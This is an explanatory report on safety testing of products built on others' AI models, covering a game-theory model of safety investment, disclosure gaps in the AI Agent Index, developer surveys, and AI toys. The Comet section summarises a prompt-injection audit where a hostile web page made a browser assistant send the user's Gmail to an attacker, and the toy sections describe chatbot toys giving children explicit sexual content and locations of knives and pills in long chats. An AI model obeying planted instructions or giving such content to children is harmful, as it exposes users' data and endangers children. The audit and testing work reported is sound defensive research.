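Both companies would gain from agreeing to do more, but the agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose they promise to add 2 units each, which would give each of them a payoff of 2. If the provider adds its 2 units and the builder then adds only 1, safety reaches 3, the builder's payoff rises to 2.5, and the provider's falls to 1, which is less than it would have had without an agreement. A provider that expects this will not add 2 units. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma,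 in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

### How a weak legal minimum can reduce safety

In this game, a rule that makes the builder responsible for meeting a minimum level of safety in the finished product can make the product less safe.

With the same numbers, suppose the law requires the builder to reach at least 1.8, which is less than the 2 the companies were already reaching. The provider can now cut its own work to zero, because the builder has to meet the requirement anyway. The builder would prefer to stop at 1, but it must either raise safety from 0 to 1.8 by itself or abandon the product and earn nothing. Raising safety brings in 1.8 and costs 1/2 × 1.8² = 1.62, leaving a payoff of 0.18, so the builder complies. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.8, and the provider's payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8 because it receives half the revenue and spends nothing.

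If the provider does no safety work, the builder does just enough to meet the legal minimum, and the provider's payoff equals that minimum. If the provider carries on as before, its payoff is 1.5. It will therefore stop its safety work when the minimum is above 1.5, while a minimum below 1.5 changes nothing. At 2, the builder can just break even by itself, and safety is the same as without the rule. So any minimum between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety, and the largest reduction, almost a quarter, comes just above 1.5.

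The table compares several rules, always with an equal split of revenue.

| Legal minimum | Provider's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Provider's payoff | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 for the builder | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.6 for the builder | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 1.8 for the builder | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 4 for the builder | 1.17 | 4 | 3.31 | 0 |
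| 1.5 for the provider | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 2 for the provider and 4 for the builder | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A strict rule for the builder alone raises safety. With a minimum of 4, the provider has to do some of the work, because otherwise the builder would give up and neither company would earn anything. But the provider does just enough to keep the builder in business, and the builder makes no profit. Adding a minimum of 2 for the provider leaves safety at 4 and gives both companies a higher payoff than they had without any rule, because the law holds them to an agreement they could not enforce themselves.

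Laufer and colleagues prove that neither result depends on these particular numbers. When safety is the only attribute, costs are quadratic as above and both companies receive some of the revenue, there is always a minimum below the unregulated level that reduces safety when it applies only to the builder. A pair of slightly higher minimums, one for each company, can also always make both better off and the product safer. The first result means only that some weak rules backfire. Many have no effect, and a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

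The size of the harmful range depends on how the companies divide the revenue. If the provider's share in the example falls from a half to a quarter, the range shrinks from 1.5–2 to 1.75–2, because the provider gains less by leaving the work to the builder.

In the full game, the companies bargain over the share after they learn the rule, so a builder that foresees a payoff of 0.18 could ask for more. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule can still backfire when the companies choose the share that maximises their joint payoff, and in their simulations it also happens under three other standard bargaining methods. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. The harmful rules were again those that fell mainly on the builder and were set just below the unregulated level.

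### What the game leaves out

The game covers safety work in general, not just testing. A provider also makes its model safer through training, and a builder can limit permissions or add filters. If a rule led the provider to cut its safety work, it might cut something other than testing. The game therefore shows why the two companies may do too little safety work in total, but not which tests they will skip.

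Treating safety as one number is a larger simplification. In the game, the builder can only raise the level of safety set by the provider, but in the experiments, adding documents or tools sometimes made a model less safe. No value of b0 or b1 can represent a flaw that exists only when a mail tool and a send tool are connected.

The game also leaves out two of the problems described earlier. Each company can see exactly how safe the product is, so neither can wrongly believe that the other has tested it. Buyers can see it too, since they pay more for every extra unit of safety. In practice, companies test partly to find out what b1 is. If buyers cannot tell a safe assistant from an unsafe one, r may be close to zero, and both companies would have little reason to invest.

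The legal minimum is also idealised, because the game assumes a regulator that can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly. The result is best taken as a warning that a duty on one company can change what the other does. Laufer and colleagues offer no evidence that any provider has reacted to a real law in this way.

### Harm that neither company pays for

The payoffs in the game include only the two companies' revenue and costs. If the office assistant leaks client files, much of the harm falls on the clients, who had no part in the deal. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI makes tasks increasingly cheap to carry out, while checking the results still takes scarce human time. It can then be rational for a company to release a system that nobody has verified, because the company keeps the gains and other people bear part of the risk.

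A first-order condition, which describes the point at which one more hour of checking stops paying for itself, makes the reasoning precise. Suppose that t hours of testing cost k(t) and leave an expected harm of H(t), and that the builder bears a share s of this harm. The builder keeps testing until

k′(t) = −s·H′(t).

The left side is the cost of one more hour of testing, and the right side is the part of the avoided harm that the builder would otherwise have paid for. The value of s would be 1 if the builder counted everyone's losses, and at any smaller value the builder stops testing too early.

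As an invented example, suppose each hour of testing costs $100 and the expected harm after t hours is $40,000/(1 + t). The condition then gives t = 20·√s − 1.

| Share of the harm that the builder bears | Hours of testing | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 19 | $2,000 |
| A quarter | 9 | $4,000 |
| One hundredth | 1 | $20,000 |

This problem would remain even if the provider and the builder merged. They would no longer have to share revenue, but the clients would still be outside the company.

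Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen. They note that the first widely used AI products made chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. An hour of an agent's work on a mailbox takes much longer to check. But their paper is a theoretical argument with sweeping forecasts, and the cost of testing can also fall. Some developers Gao and colleagues interviewed already used language models to write test questions or grade answers. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, since an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

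### Do reputation and customers' demands solve the problem?

Builders also have good commercial reasons to test. A leak of client files could ruin a firm of eight people, whatever the liability terms in its contract. Hopkins and colleagues note that a problem that began elsewhere in a company's supply chain can damage the company's reputation. The office assistant carries the builder's name, so customers will probably blame the builder first, even if the problem originated in the provider's model.

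The interviews contain several examples of this pressure. The virtual-reality engineer who was glad to avoid customers also worried that any flaw would make his company look bad. Another interviewee's team held sessions to work out how people might have a bad experience with its body-scanning product, then changed the design after user trials. Other interviewees thought a reputation for responsible AI would help win sales. One said his company had cancelled a contract after the press covered a customer's unethical use of its software.

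Customers can have a similar influence. A developer working on a banking application told Gao and colleagues that its customers gave particular priority to privacy. Hopkins and colleagues write that large business customers can have notable influence even over model providers. A bank about to buy ten thousand licences can reasonably demand test results for its own configuration. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to verify AI systems to become one of the main competitive advantages a company can have.

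These pressures probably explain much of the testing that builders already do. Laufer and colleagues' game partly includes them, because r measures how much more buyers will pay for a safer product. In the example, doubling r from 2 to 4 would double unregulated safety from 2 to 4, but a single company would then choose 8. Stronger demand for safety therefore raises the level of safety but doesn't remove the gap caused by dividing the revenue.

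Customers don't always push for more testing. Some people Widder and Nafus interviewed feared that raising ethical questions would slow sales or drive customers away. One said his company was too focused on growth for ethical AI to be a big concern. The problems that did get attention tended to be ones the public already knew about, especially bias and privacy, for which scandals and laws had given engineers a shared vocabulary. Concern for reputation may therefore push companies to test for familiar failures more than to test a new combination of tools that has not yet caused a scandal.

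It also works better when buyers can recognise a good test. The accountancy practice has less bargaining power than a bank and probably employs no one who could judge a security report. If it asks the builder for evidence of safety, the builder could send the provider's system card, which may describe hundreds of careful tests of the model. The practice might accept that, even though none of those tests involved the office assistant.

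## How common is it for the combined product to go untested?

Counting untested products would require companies' private test records, which outsiders rarely see. Researchers have instead counted published information about companies' tests, measures proposed by academics, and practices reported by developers. The AI Agent Index, the survey of thirty agents mentioned earlier, has the most detailed count of published tests.

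### How the Index works

Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to the 30 products that met their criteria. They found the candidates by asking AI research tools for significant agents, then checked them against existing lists. To qualify, a product had to be able to carry out complex tasks with little supervision, make changes in other systems and cope with varied instructions. It had to be prominent, for example by attracting at least 10,000 searches or having a developer worth $1 billion or more. The product also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and general-purpose.

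Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all, using documents, websites and demonstrations. Another researcher reviewed every entry. The team opened accounts to look at some products but ran no tests of its own. In December 2025 it sent each developer a draft and allowed about four weeks for corrections. The entries describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and the figures here come from the May 2026 version of the paper.

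Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover protective measures, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), the risks evaluated, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark performance, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents.

### What companies publish about thirty agents

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). In the other 37 fields, 92 of 1,110 entries (about 8%) were empty. Companies evidently publish much more about what their agents do than about how safe those agents are.

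The 135 empty entries don't all indicate missing tests, though. An empty entry under known incidents may mean there were none, and a company can test thoroughly without paying outsiders to report flaws. The fields on testing are more useful. For 25 of the 30 products, the researchers found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information on outside testing. They could document outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The remaining four presumably had partial information.

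The paper lists four products as having a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. Another passage names only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card, and the entry for Claude Code relies on the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which covers a model but has a section on the misuse of agents.

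All four agent system cards in the AI Agent Index come from companies that train their own models. OpenAI, for example, can test ChatGPT Agent from the model to the browser because it controls both. Staufer and colleagues write that only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers run their own proprietary models, and those companies make about half of the thirty products in the Index. The other half are mostly integrated products in the sense used here, because they depend on someone else's model, and none of them has an agent system card.

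Disclosure also varies with the type of product.

| Type of product | Products | Safety entries | Empty entries | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| Browser agents, which operate websites for the user | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |

The difference between enterprise and browser agents is too small to mean much, especially with only five browser agents. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, used an earlier version of the data, in which browser agents had a slightly higher share of empty entries than enterprise agents (64% against 63%). Chat applications had the lowest share in both versions. Seven of the twelve chat applications come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may explain much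 of the gap.

Makers of enterprise agents tend to treat safety as compliance and data security. Many hold certificates such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. Such certificates do not establish whether an agent would obey an instruction in a stranger's email. Some makers also leave protection to the customer. Seven of the thirteen enterprise products describe optional safeguards that customers can set up, but no sandboxing.

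Disclosure is not much better for the most autonomous products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies thirteen agents with the highest levels of autonomy and finds published safety evaluations of the agent for only four.

### Comet: an outside test that stayed private

Comet is a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Staufer and colleagues place it near the top of a five-level autonomy scale, where the user directs every step at level 1 and only watches at level 5. Once given a task, Comet generally proceeds without asking for approval. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists "None found" for internal safety results, outside testing and benchmark performance.

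Perplexity had in fact hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the browser before launch, and the firm did so in April 2025. But Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) did not appear until 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cut-off. Cambridge's press release, which called Comet one of the least transparent products in the Index, happened to come out the same day.

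The auditors first mapped how the assistant's tools could carry data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built several demonstration attacks. In each one, when a user asked for a summary of a web page that the attacker controlled, the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker. The office assistant could fail in a very similar way. The auditors could not have found this problem by testing the model alone, because they needed the browser, its tools and a logged-in mail account.

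Perplexity's head of security says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before the launch on 9 July 2025. Brave, a rival browser maker, later disclosed another weakness. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how instructions planted in a web page could still affect the released product. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* dates the disclosure to 20 August and reports that several security groups had found critical weaknesses by October.

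Perplexity therefore commissioned a system-level test of Comet that covered the right kind of attack, but the released version was still vulnerable. The test may have missed the attacks that outsiders later found, Perplexity's fixes may not have fully stopped them, or the browser may have changed between April and July.

Perplexity also reports that its protective system, BrowseSafe, detects 91% of prompt injection attacks, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*. This figure measures only one component. The risk to a Comet user also depends on how the assistant responds to the attacks BrowseSafe misses and what the assistant has permission to do.

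### Breeze: compliance documents without test results

HubSpot's Breeze lets a business make its own agents by filling in templates. Agents ask for approval by default, but customers can also set them to start automatically, for example when a database record changes, and these agents can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues put these at level 5. They note as a partial safeguard that Breeze agents work mostly inside the company's own databases and tools, so a mistake has fewer ways to reach the outside world.

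HubSpot reported that an outside firm had done a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The company's own safety card, *Breeze Agents*, still gave few details in April 2026. It lists the same three security frameworks for each of fourteen agents, including ones that answer customers and research sales prospects, but gives no test results, so customers cannot learn from it how often an agent failed.

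Other sources have since published some results. In August 2026, *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, a page on the software review marketplace G2, reported that the customer-service agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 tasks. Its answers scored 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy. The test covered the combined product, but it mainly measured whether the agent does its job. It didn't show how the agent would handle a customer trying to extract another customer's records.

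The evidence therefore supports the claim that no safety test of Breeze has been published, but not that none was run. Outsiders can see even less of the customer's part of the product, because each business chooses its own templates, tools and approval settings.

### What an empty entry can hide

The "None found" in Comet's entry was accurate about public information, even though a test had taken place. Other products with empty entries may also have been tested privately. Salesforce, whose Agentforce is one of the enterprise products in the Index, describes in *How we build trusted AI* attacks by its own testers and trials in which employees act out realistic situations. A buyer can learn from this that testing happens, but needs the results to judge the product.

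Developers had four weeks to respond to an email and fill the gaps. About 23% replied in some form, with substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. The lack of a reply is weak evidence either way. A company might have ignored the email because it had nothing to report, because its audit was confidential, or because its staff were away for Christmas and New Year, which fell within the four weeks.

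The thirty products are also unusual because the Index leaves out products for a single field, such as agents that only write code or analyse legal documents, and systems that companies use internally. Most products from small builders would not be prominent enough to include, probably including the office assistant and a talking toy. Small builders have fewer staff to write system cards, so they may publish even less, although a product with one narrow task is also easier to test. Staufer and colleagues say only that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

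The 2025 edition is also out of date, though it was still the current one in June 2026. Comet's audit and G2's results for Breeze have already changed the public record for two products, and developers of the other 28 may also have published tests since the cut-off.

### Few measures cover a whole system

Even a willing builder may struggle to find a suitable test. *Measuring What Matters* by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) drew on 257 academic papers to collect 791 ways to measure whether an AI system meets ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. The study is separate from the testing framework of the same name described earlier. The researchers sorted the measures by the part of the system each one examines. Some measures cover more than one part, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

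Of the 791 measures, 57.3% target the model, 42.6% its output, about a quarter how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of audits of how AI components fit together, cites the same study and reports that only 3% target the full system, or about two dozen measures. Fifteen of those assess sustainability, for example by adding up the total energy a system uses, which leaves roughly ten for everything else.

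The measures are also little help in deciding whether a product is safe enough. Only 27% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Rismani and colleagues found no case where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users later experienced.

These figures cover tests that academics proposed, so they don't show what companies ran. The main search covered papers published up to August 2023, before most of today's agents existed, and it excluded measures that did not refer to an ethical principle. A newer search would probably find more tests for complete agents. Still, the shortage is consistent with the survey by Gao and colleagues, in which developers complained about missing benchmarks.

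### What developers say they do

The best direct evidence on builders' habits comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users and surveyed 306 people building agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or in a pilot. Most of the interviewed teams seem to have been application builders in the sense used here, since 17 of the 20 used closed models, often Claude or GPT.

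Fifteen of the 20 teams (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. These teams still did some testing, relying on user feedback, monitoring of the live product, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. All three methods can show how the complete product behaves, but they need real users, so teams learn some of this after release.

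The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One wrote its test from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as support tickets and logs. Other teams had practical reasons for not building one. Regulated fields had little public data, and collecting and labelling data could take months. One team said a standard benchmark was infeasible because each client had its own tools and localised dialogue.

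In the survey, 74% of those who answered relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used another model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules, with many combining these methods. But only 31 of the 86 answered this question. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the true figure for human checking could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 86%. They were not a random sample, as Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through events, online groups and their own contacts. They caution against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

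The 74% also combines two activities. Some teams had experts judge the agent's answers during development, which is a form of testing. Others had people approve the agent's suggestions while it was in use, which can prevent harm even if no one tested the product beforehand. So the survey cannot show how many teams ran a system-level test before release.

The interviewed teams said they prioritized quality and correctness over security, which they handled mostly by limiting what the agent could do, for example by letting it read data but not change it. Such limits can work well, but one that nobody has tried to get around may be weaker than its designers think, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. People checking the office assistant's summaries would soon notice a wrong date, but they would not find out how it treats a planted command unless someone sent it one.

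### Where disclosures and developers' accounts disagree

Of the 30 products in the Index, 25 have no published internal safety results, which makes testing look rare. But some form of testing looks normal from developers' accounts. Most of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed described doing some, and the teams that spoke to Pan and colleagues all seem to have had some way of checking their agents' work.

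Both can be true, because a team can test without publishing. Much of the checking developers describe would also be hard to publish. An expert's opinion of last week's answers or a drop in complaints after an update may help a team improve its product, but neither produces anything like a system card. About half of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues served the company's own employees, so their developers had little reason to publish anything about them.

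The two sources also describe different products. Staufer and colleagues chose agents that can act with little supervision, whereas 68% of the agents in the survey took no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Human checking is a more reasonable substitute for formal tests when a person sees the work every few steps. It offers much less protection for an enterprise agent that starts when an email arrives and finishes before anyone looks.

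The evidence on security is more consistent. Few companies publish tests of how their agents respond to attack, and the interviewed teams said security was not their first concern. Comet is an exception on the second point, since Perplexity paid for an attack test before launch. But Perplexity is a prominent company with a security team, and a firm of eight people might not be able to afford the same audit.

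### Can anyone estimate the share of untested products?

There is no defensible percentage for integrated products as a whole, because there is no complete list of them to sample from and any survey of public documents would miss private tests. Developers who agree to interviews may also be more careful than those who decline.

Even among the thirty products in the Index, the share without any safety test could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. At least six had some kind of test: five had published internal safety results, and Comet was later found to have had an outside audit. The other 24 may all have been tested privately, or none may have been. Accepting HubSpot's and Salesforce's own statements would lower the upper limit only slightly.

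The answer also depends on what counts as a test. If it's enough for a few people to try the finished product and read its answers, the interviews suggest that only a minority of products go completely untested, at least among teams willing to talk to researchers. Untested products are probably much more common if a test must include deliberate attacks on the combined product, but no survey here measures how much more.

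A stricter standard would require someone to have tested the exact configuration that a customer uses. Under that standard, the answer doesn't depend on surveys. Even the small assistant in the earlier example had 768 configurations, of which a builder might carefully test a few dozen. Most customers who change the default settings of such a product are therefore likely to be using a combination that nobody has tested.

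## What happened when adult chatbots were built into children's toys?

In a talking toy, a microphone picks up the child's voice, software turns it into text, and the toy maker's system sends that text to a language model along with its own instructions. A synthetic voice then reads the reply aloud. The toy maker is the application builder, and the finished toy is the combined product. Anyone can buy one and talk to it at length, so outsiders have run system-level tests that the companies have not published.

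### The first tests of Kumma

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for less than $200 each. One couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to test. Researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult topics, first at the start of a conversation and then in sessions lasting ten minutes to an hour. No children took part. The toys did not always give the same answer twice, so *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) presents the answers as a sample and gives no failure rates.

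The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked another model on a website. The other two toys were Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, and Curio's Grok, a plush rocket unrelated to xAI's model of the same name.

| | Kumma | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o by default | Unclear; Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among companies that may receive data | Unclear |
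| Dangerous objects | Gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave a location for plastic bags only | Gave locations for matches and plastic bags |
| Adult topics, early in a chat | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Usually changed the subject | Usually referred the user to an adult |
| Adult topics, long chats | Discussed sex explicitly | Kept to its limits | Could not hold a long chat |

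In one session that began with a children's cartoon, a tester mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the term, listed several practices and asked about the user's own preferences. In other sessions it described sexual role play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the testers had not brought up. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would probably not ask the same questions. They worry that the bear could respond to one unsuitable word by making the conversation more explicit.

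The sexual conversations and the advice on where to find matches, knives and pills came from GPT-4o. The bear gave its widely reported steps for lighting a match after the testers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. Any owner could make the same switch, so even a thorough test of Kumma with its default model would have left part of the product untested.

Miko 3's speech recognition sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. The robot then talked about the game, even with the user's age set to five. Typed questions would not have revealed this fault, because the model's reply made sense for the text it received. The Miko app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour, an error the builder could have caught by timing the robot's use.

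### Why a short test would miss the problem

When testers raised adult topics early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid them or refer the user to an adult. Kumma gave explicit answers later in the conversation. OpenAI had described this weakness in August 2025, three months before PIRG published its findings. It wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation gets longer. Murray and colleagues, who quote this statement, add that safeguards are especially likely to fail when the user approaches a topic gradually.

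The builder can largely control how long a conversation runs. Kumma asked follow-up questions, which encouraged the user to keep talking. Miko 3 usually treated each prompt as the start of a new conversation, and even its chat mode remembered only a few prompts at a time. This probably made it a duller companion, but it gave unsuitable topics less chance to develop. Long conversations don't always lead to failure, though, and Curio's Grok stayed within its limits during them.

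An invented example shows how much the length of a test can matter. Suppose a toy has a 0.5% chance of giving an unsuitable answer in each of the first 20 exchanges of a conversation, and a 3% chance in each exchange after that. A 15-minute test with 20 exchanges finds a problem with probability

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 10%.

A single one-hour conversation with 80 exchanges finds one with probability

1 − 0.995^20 × 0.97^60 ≈ 85%.

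Four separate 15-minute tests also take an hour, but together they find a problem only 33% of the time, because each new conversation starts again at the lower rate. A benchmark of single questions would have the same weakness. Murray and colleagues advise parents to try a toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child.

### The suspension, the audit and the return

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week. An OpenAI spokesperson told the US broadcaster NPR that the suspension was "for violating our policies" (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and was carrying out a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to an AFP story carried by LexisNexis.

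The toys were soon back on sale. Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice* quotes a statement of 25 November in which FoloToy announced a gradual return after "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". FoloToy also said it had upgraded its content moderation and the safeguards in its cloud service. It does not seem to have published what it tested or the results.

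Reports conflict about which model the bear used when it returned. Must Share News reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a service from the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo found the words "powered by GPT-4o" on the site. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options in the web portal where owners choose a model. But when PIRG asked OpenAI in early 2026, the company said FoloToy's access was still revoked, as Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

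Some of FoloToy's text may have been out of date or untrue. Landymore also suggests that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. An outsider cannot tell which model FoloToy used in its week of testing, or whether customers then received the same one.

*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that when PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink. A different model, better filters or both could explain the change. The improvement suggests that FoloToy could have made the bear safer before first selling it, and that a week or two of work was enough to make a visible difference.

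### What had the companies tested before the sale?

Before publishing, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and avoid exposing them to unsuitable content. It also said it gives developers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but did not say it had tested Kumma. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether developers have to use those tools, or whether the toy makers did.

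FoloToy's public statements are about the audit it began after PIRG's findings. Its website had not claimed strong safeguards for children. The available evidence therefore supports the label "no test published" for Kumma as first sold. Neither company has said that it skipped testing, and no regulator or court appears to have found that either did, so the evidence does not support the label "no test made".

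R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's toy research, thinks the companies could easily have spotted many of the problems if they had looked harder. In a press release from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, she said the public has "practically no idea how AI toys are being tested before release". FoloToy could probably have found Kumma's worst behaviour by spending an hour with the bear. But it could also have asked a hundred separate questions, received mostly evasive answers and concluded that the bear was safe. That would count as a test that did not cover the failure.

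In December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent questions to the heads of six toy makers, including FoloToy, Curio and Miko (Fairplay, 2026). The following month, Fairplay sent toy companies its own letter, backed by about a hundred experts and organisations, asking how they test their products. No company seems to have published an answer, although some may have replied privately.

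### Signing up as a toy maker

PIRG next looked at what model providers ask developers who want to build a toy, and published its study, *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, on 2 March 2026. Its researchers applied to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic for developer access. They used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The name was a fairly strong sign that the applicant wanted to build AI toys.

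Landymore reports that four of the five providers asked applicants for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's questions did not stop the researchers from building the bear, though they could have given the company a reason to look at the account later.

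OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar users under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars users under 18. But OpenAI lets toy makers build products with its models for younger children if they keep those children safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products intended for minors, but it did not ask PIRG during sign-up whether its product was for minors. PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini.

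Da Costa puts the number of toys using OpenAI's models at more than 20. These counts rest largely on what sellers say about their own products, and Kumma shows how unreliable such claims can be. The counts also can't be added together, because one toy may offer several models.

Cross argues that it makes no sense for a company with no child-safe chatbot of its own to let anyone with a credit card build one for children. In a letter to supporters, PIRG's president, Park (2026), similarly objects to AI companies outsourcing child safety to firms that the public knows nothing about. A provider could answer that its age limit applies to the unmodified chatbot, and that a toy maker can add instructions and filters suited to a five-year-old. PIRG's first tests give this answer some support, because Curio's Grok seemed to rely partly on OpenAI's technology and still did much better than Kumma. But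 children's safety then depends on the toy maker doing that work well, and the provider can't tell whether it has from a sign-up form that asks for a credit card.

OpenAI's reply to the study was again about what happens after a developer has access. The company said that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it uses classifiers, which automatically flag certain kinds of text, to help prevent harm to minors. This monitoring can catch problems that no test would anticipate, but a child may already have heard the answer by the time a classifier flags the conversation.

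A classifier may also need to be told what kind of product it is monitoring. The same frank conversation about sex might be acceptable in an app for adults but plainly unsuitable in a teddy bear. Cross told Landymore that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone planning to make a product for children. With that list, a provider could apply stricter filters to those accounts or buy a few of the toys and test them.

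### Later tests

Two sets of tests in 2026 covered more toys. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, assessed Curio's Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. It advised against AI toys for children aged five and under and urged extreme caution for older children. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable, with content about drugs, sex and risky activities. That share depends heavily on the questions the testers chose, so it does not estimate how often a child would hear such an answer in ordinary play.

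Klein (2026) reports in *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* that Curio responded to the assessment but Bondu and Miko did not. Curio had also replied to PIRG's first findings, saying that it had "meticulously designed" its safeguards and was working on the issues PIRG raised, according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. In that statement, Curio claimed careful design but gave no test results.

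PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report. Kumma now cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, much as Kumma's had a year earlier. GoLabs' AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit advice.

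The bunny had already failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Alilo said at the time that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review and verification process". If that process included tests of the finished toy, those tests either did not cover the long conversations or led to a repair that did not work. PIRG concluded only that whatever Alilo had changed was insufficient. Of all the toys, the bunny comes closest to fitting the label "a test that did not cover the failure", but no one can apply that label with confidence unless Alilo publishes what it did.

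Some of the faults had little to do with the language model, so a provider could miss them however long it tested the model. Ropet, a robotic pet, unexpectedly took photographs of a researcher, including when its "Minor Mode" was on, which the maker claims prevents new photographs.

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to follow applicable laws, and eBay gave a similar answer. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), a post on the toy blog toynews-online.biz, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have withdrawn two of the tested toys. Withdrawing a toy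 from sale is weaker than a recall because it does nothing about the toys families already own.

### California's ban

Toys sold in the United States must already pass independent tests for hazards such as lead and sharp edges. California has chosen to temporarily ban toys with built-in chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Senate Bill 867, on 10 September 2026, after it passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires four years later.

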